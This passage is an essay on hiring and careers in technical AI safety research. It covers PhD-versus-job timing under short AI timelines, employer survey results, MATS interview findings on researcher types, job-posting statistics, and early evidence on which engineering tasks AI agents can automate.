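Outsiders struggle to get senior jobs like these because employers also want good strategic judgement about AI safety, which people outside the field have few chances to demonstrate. Many organisations therefore promote their own junior staff. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate they could trust to make decisions as the organisation's leaders would. A programmer who joins a safety team as a contributor may have a better chance of getting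 such a job than an experienced manager who has never worked on AI safety.

### Should short timelines rule out a PhD?

Hilton argued in 2023 that the decision to do a PhD shouldn't depend much on when transformative AI will arrive. He thought that differences in personal fit usually mattered more than a delay, and that nobody knew the date. Students can also do useful research during a PhD, people in any new career spend their first couple of years learning, and a student who finds out that time is short can drop out.

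Leike disagreed almost at once. In 2018 he had urged people to do a PhD if they could, but by August 2023 a reader of Todd's older review was quoting him from a newer 80,000 Hours interview as saying, "You should just go work on the problem now." Leike doubted that someone starting a PhD would have enough time.

Hilton's claim was easier to defend when he made it. A PhD takes four to six years, so a student who started in 2023 would finish between 2027 and 2029, perhaps a decade before the end of the 2030s. A student who starts in autumn 2026 will finish between 2030 and 2032, and Clark thinks AI research will probably be automated before then.

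But a 60% chance of automation by 2028 doesn't by itself make a PhD a mistake. Suppose a contributor does one unit of useful research a year for five years and two units a year after that. A PhD student does half a unit a year for five years, then three units a year as a lead. Suppose also that human research stops mattering after two years with a probability of 60%, and after 15 years otherwise. (This is harsher than Clark's forecast, since people might still do useful safety research after AI research is automated.)

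| Choice | Research done if time is short (60%) | Research done if time is long (40%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a PhD | 1 | 32.5 | 13.6 |
| Take a job now | 2 | 25 | 11.2 |

The PhD is the better choice because most of the research happens in the long future, where the training is worthwhile. If the PhD only made this person as productive as the contributor, at two units a year, the job would be better in both futures. This supports Hilton's view that fit matters a great deal.

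The table counts a unit of research as equally valuable in both futures, but Todd's emphasis on urgency suggests that it is worth more in the short one. Work done just before AI research is automated might affect how safely that happens. If each unit in the short future is worth five times as much, the two choices are equally valuable, and above that the job is better. Timelines can therefore matter a lot to someone who is ready to contribute now, but they matter less to someone who would spend the next two years learning in either place and would leave the PhD if the evidence changed.

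## Do surveys of employers support the advice?

80,000 Hours also surveyed leaders in the effective altruism community in 2016, 2017 and 2018 about what they needed as employers, and helped to run similar surveys in 2019 and 2024. The results are useful evidence about the community's general needs, but they don't show whether AI safety was shorter of engineers or of researchers. Few respondents worked at organisations that did technical AI research, and no survey up to 2019 listed the two roles separately.

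### What leaders wanted

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 16 organisations which of six roles they were looking to fill, and published the answers in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of*. Ten wanted generalist researchers, who can investigate a wide range of open-ended questions. Seven wanted web developers and seven wanted managers. The list had no AI option, though two respondents asked for maths or AI researchers in their comments.

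A year later, 80,000 Hours added the option "machine learning / AI technical expertise". It gave the new list to 38 people for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017), and a similar one to 37 people for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). In 2018, respondents were asked what types of talent their own organisation would need more of over the next five years, and what types effective altruism as a whole would need. They could pick up to six of 23 options for each question. The table shows how many people picked each skill.

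| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole community, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole community, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| ML/AI technical expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Software development | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The 2018 respondents also rated how much shortages of talent and funding held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Talent averaged 2.8 and funding 1.5. Many organisations gave low ratings to both, and 80,000 Hours suggested that they might be short of insights or management capacity instead.

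Leaders saw different needs in their own organisations and in the wider community. Nineteen thought the community needed more ML or AI expertise, but only 11 needed it in their own organisation. The gap was larger for policy experts, whom 23 wanted for the community and 7 for their own organisation. Slightly more leaders wanted managers for their own organisation than for the community. This pattern makes sense if every organisation has to manage people but only a few do machine learning. It also means that much of the apparent demand for AI expertise was leaders' opinion about shortages outside their own organisations.

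The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs events and other projects for the community, repeated the question with 80,000 Hours in July 2019. It sent the survey to 56 people and 33 replied. According to Rethink Charity (2019), which compared the answers with community members' skills, ML and AI expertise received about 7% of the responses to each question. The 2018 counts work out at about 11% for the community and 6% for respondents' own organisations, but a handful of people could account for the difference. Many respondents added that they were short of management and training capacity. One said their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better.

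Rethink Priorities (2024) surveyed 25 attendees of a meeting on the direction of the effective altruism movement and seven people from other organisations. Respondents rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills across the movement over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7, and a wide variety of technical skills scored lower. But the organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on branding and funding, so these ratings are very weak evidence about which skills an AI safety team lacks.

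### Why the surveys can't rank engineers and researchers

The surveys up to 2019 reached only a few people who might have known:

| Survey | Respondents | From MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI | From the Future of Humanity Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16 organisations | 1 organisation | 1 organisation |
| 2017 | 38 people | 3 | 3 |
| 2018 | 37 people | 4 | 2 |
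| 2019 | 33 people | 2 | 4 |

The Future of Humanity Institute did some technical safety research, but much of its work was on other subjects. So in 2018 four of the 37 respondents came from organisations that clearly did technical AI work, or six on a generous count. At least 13 of the 19 votes for ML and AI expertise as a need of the community that year therefore came from people who worked elsewhere. Even the six may not all have done technical work themselves, since OpenAI and DeepMind also employed people on strategy. In 2017, the respondent from DeepMind had recently joined from another organisation in the survey, and 80,000 Hours called including them slightly odd.

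The survey also listed "ML/AI technical expertise" as a single option, a problem that a better sample wouldn't have solved. A leader who couldn't find anyone to debug training code would have picked it, as would one who couldn't find anyone to choose research questions. The result would therefore have been the same whether all 19 people were thinking of engineers or of research scientists.

The low score for software development is also weak evidence about the advice. Only two people thought the community needed more of it, a few months before 80,000 Hours encouraged software engineers to retrain. But most of the organisations surveyed didn't build AI systems, and 80,000 Hours suspected that skills usually scored low because the community already had plenty of people with them. Rethink Charity's figures support that suspicion. Among 1,206 community members who listed areas in which they had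 at least three years of work or graduate study, 27% listed software engineering, 8.5% machine learning and 1% (13 people) technical AI safety. The large number of engineers gave 80,000 Hours a reason to encourage them to retrain, though the figures don't show how many were good enough for the jobs.

80,000 Hours also asked leaders in 2018 how much a major funder should pay to add to the community someone who could get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. That suggests leaders thought the work had a high impact, but the question again grouped together everyone who might do it.

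### What "talent gaps" meant

80,000 Hours' article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) had popularised the idea that organisations were shorter of people than of money. Some readers took this to mean that any generally capable person could easily get a job. On 12 November 2018, ten days after the interview with Olsson and Ziegler, 80,000 Hours tried to correct this misreading in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. In April 2019 it added notices to the 2015 article and the survey reports, warning that both might mislead people who hadn't read the clarification.

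The main correction was that fields are short of specific skills, and hardly ever of talent in general. For AI, 80,000 Hours listed ML researchers who understood safety, especially those "able to do field-defining work", along with strategy and policy researchers, people skilled in operations, and policy experts who could work in government. The list didn't mention engineers, but it was only an example, and "ML researchers" might have included some. Still, anyone who also heard the podcast that month could reasonably have wondered whether 80,000 Hours thought researchers or engineers were scarcer.

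The clarification also explained why organisations could value their staff so highly and still reject most applicants. In the 2018 survey, the median leader would have needed $450,000 in compensation to lose a typical recent junior hire for three years, and $3 million for a senior one. These sums applied to people the organisation had already chosen and trained. A new hire takes time to find and train, and might not work out.

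Suppose 200 people apply to a team and only four can do the work. The team hires all four and would gladly take six more like them, but it still turns away 98% of its applicants. Now suppose another team has 50 suitable applicants and enough money for four. It also turns away 98%, although it has no shortage of suitable people. The rejection rate is the same, but a good engineer adds far more to the first team, which would otherwise have left a post empty. (A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of 80,000 Hours' article pointed out that Walmart in Washington, DC hired only about 2.6% of its applicants.)

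Higher pay doesn't always solve the problem. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract one more person. Counting the raises, the eleventh employee costs about twice the old salary.

The 2024 survey came closer to measuring replaceability. Rethink Priorities asked organisations how much money would compensate them for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would compensate them for leaving the post empty. The averages were about $89,000 and $272,000 for a junior post, and $455,000 and $1.45 million for a senior one. By these estimates, the second choice would have supplied about two-thirds of the value of the hire. Some respondents found the questions confusing, and their answers often differed by a factor of 100 or more, so this fraction is very rough. Still, an engineer who counts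 the whole value of a job as their own contribution is probably overestimating that contribution considerably.

The confusion continued after the clarification. A February 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, was about why top candidates still struggled to find jobs. One commenter, Nick Laing, asked whether the field needed more jobs before anyone encouraged more people to join it.

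### What AI safety teams told MATS

Better evidence comes from the MATS training programme, which wants to know whom employers will hire. In the winter and spring of 2024 its staff held 31 interviews with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) divided researchers into three types (this is Carson Jones of MATS, not Andy Jones of Anthropic):

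- Connectors develop new research directions by linking theory to experiments. Christiano was one of their examples.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to decide what to try next. Olah was one of theirs.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are at their best managing people and projects.

Most Connectors would make natural research leads. An Iterator might be a research engineer or a research scientist, so these categories don't settle the old question about job titles. But they distinguish running experiments from devising a research agenda, which the leaders' surveys never did.

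Most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies, like the invented team with three engineers, had more ideas than they could test, and they wanted experienced people to work through the backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first, ahead of ML engineers, which suggests they wanted people who could judge what to try next as well as write the code. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed Amplifiers more.

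Hardly anyone was looking for another Connector. Most small organisations had grown around one founder's vision and wanted people to help carry it out. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, they said the ideas "would have to be really good."

This is compatible with 80,000 Hours' view that research leads have more impact, since a small organisation can depend heavily on its founder's choices and still need only one founder. But it means that someone who trained to set research agendas could have struggled to find a job, while a good experimentalist was in demand. Even so, yams and colleagues thought that people from outside the field might need six months or more of training to become useful Iterators, and that nearly every role at the largest companies required very strong software skills.

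The interviews were anonymous, and MATS published its own summary of the consensus without saying how many people held each view. Interviewees also disagreed about what the field would need in future.

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. By then many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but it had too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to spend couldn't take on many juniors, because each senior researcher could mentor only a few before the quality of supervision fell. So they hired people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues who had worked with the candidate.

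This fits the shortage of managers that 80,000 Hours had described in 2023, but Teichman's interviewees needed people who could guide research as well as manage staff. The advice to engineers also looks too optimistic in one respect. At the largest AI companies, engineers need years of industry experience to work on building safety measures into products. The companies mostly fill these jobs from their own staff, so even a strong programmer from outside may have little chance of getting one.

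The shortage of supervisors may get worse as more people train. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. Hilton had estimated that only about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risk from AI in 2022, although the field has grown since then and some people complete more than one fellowship. The review also noted that research managers are particularly hard to find, and that people don't have to be great researchers to be great at managing research.

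Teichman described his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also benefits if employers value the kind of fellowship it runs. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that MATS hadn't formally checked.

### What employers advertised

Job advertisements record what employers were trying to hire for, so they depend less on memory than general impressions do. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with the main skills required. The table shows the results for all employers, for six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) and for the UK's AI Security Institute.

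| Skills tagged | All postings (3,654) | AI companies (645) | AI Security Institute (215) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 33% |
| Both | 10% | 17% | 21% |

Employers overall asked for research about twice as often as software engineering, but the AI companies asked for the two about equally often. Employers also asked for research in nearly half of software engineering postings, so a programmer who learns to do research can apply for many more jobs.

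About half of the companies' software engineering postings were also tagged as information security (protecting computer systems and data from attack), so the 39% should not be read as demand for ML engineers on safety teams. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* pointed out that nearly half of all the AI companies' postings required security skills, although few training programmes teach them. A software engineer who knows about security may therefore have good options that the debate over engineers and researchers leaves out.

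Postings also don't show which jobs were hard to fill. An employer might advertise once and hire five people, or advertise the same job several times because nobody suitable applied. Many senior posts never appear on a public job board. And 80,000 Hours lists jobs because it thinks they could have a high impact, so its board isn't an independent check on its advice.

Of 349 postings for leadership roles, with titles such as chief, head or director, 52% required management skills and only 9% required research skills. The 9% may understate how often people who set research directions need research skills, because a research lead could have the title "research scientist" and so be left out of this group.

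### Which engineering work can AI agents do?

This evidence describes demand for people, and AI agents can now do some of the same work. Teichman's interviewees thought automation was raising the standard for new hires. Senior engineers got far more out of AI tools because they could see when the generated code was poorly designed. Junior engineers often accepted it uncritically and built up code that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

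Employers still strongly preferred Iterators in late 2025. But most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. That would reverse the priorities of 2024. This is a forecast, and someone who relies on it to spend five years learning to set research agendas is taking a considerable risk.

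There is now some direct evidence about which tasks are being automated first. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of a group of research tasks without help. Researchers had given the agents these tasks, which would have taken a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers.

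A new research engineer might expect to watch training runs for problems. Inference code is closer to the large-scale systems engineering that Andy Jones said Anthropic was short of in 2021. The figures therefore fit what Teichman heard, that automation threatens junior work before senior work. But they come from one company and cover AI research in general, not just safety research. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and may have kept the ones they expected the agents to fail.

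Automation can change which hire is most useful even if it doesn't replace any engineers. The invented team has twelve ideas a year and its three engineers can test only six, so a fourth engineer would help. If agents double the number of tests each engineer can run, the same three can test all twelve ideas, and a fourth adds nothing. With any further speed-up, the engineers would be waiting for the leads to come up with ideas. Agents might also help the leads produce more ideas, and the team could then need more engineers again, but only if the new ideas are worth testing.
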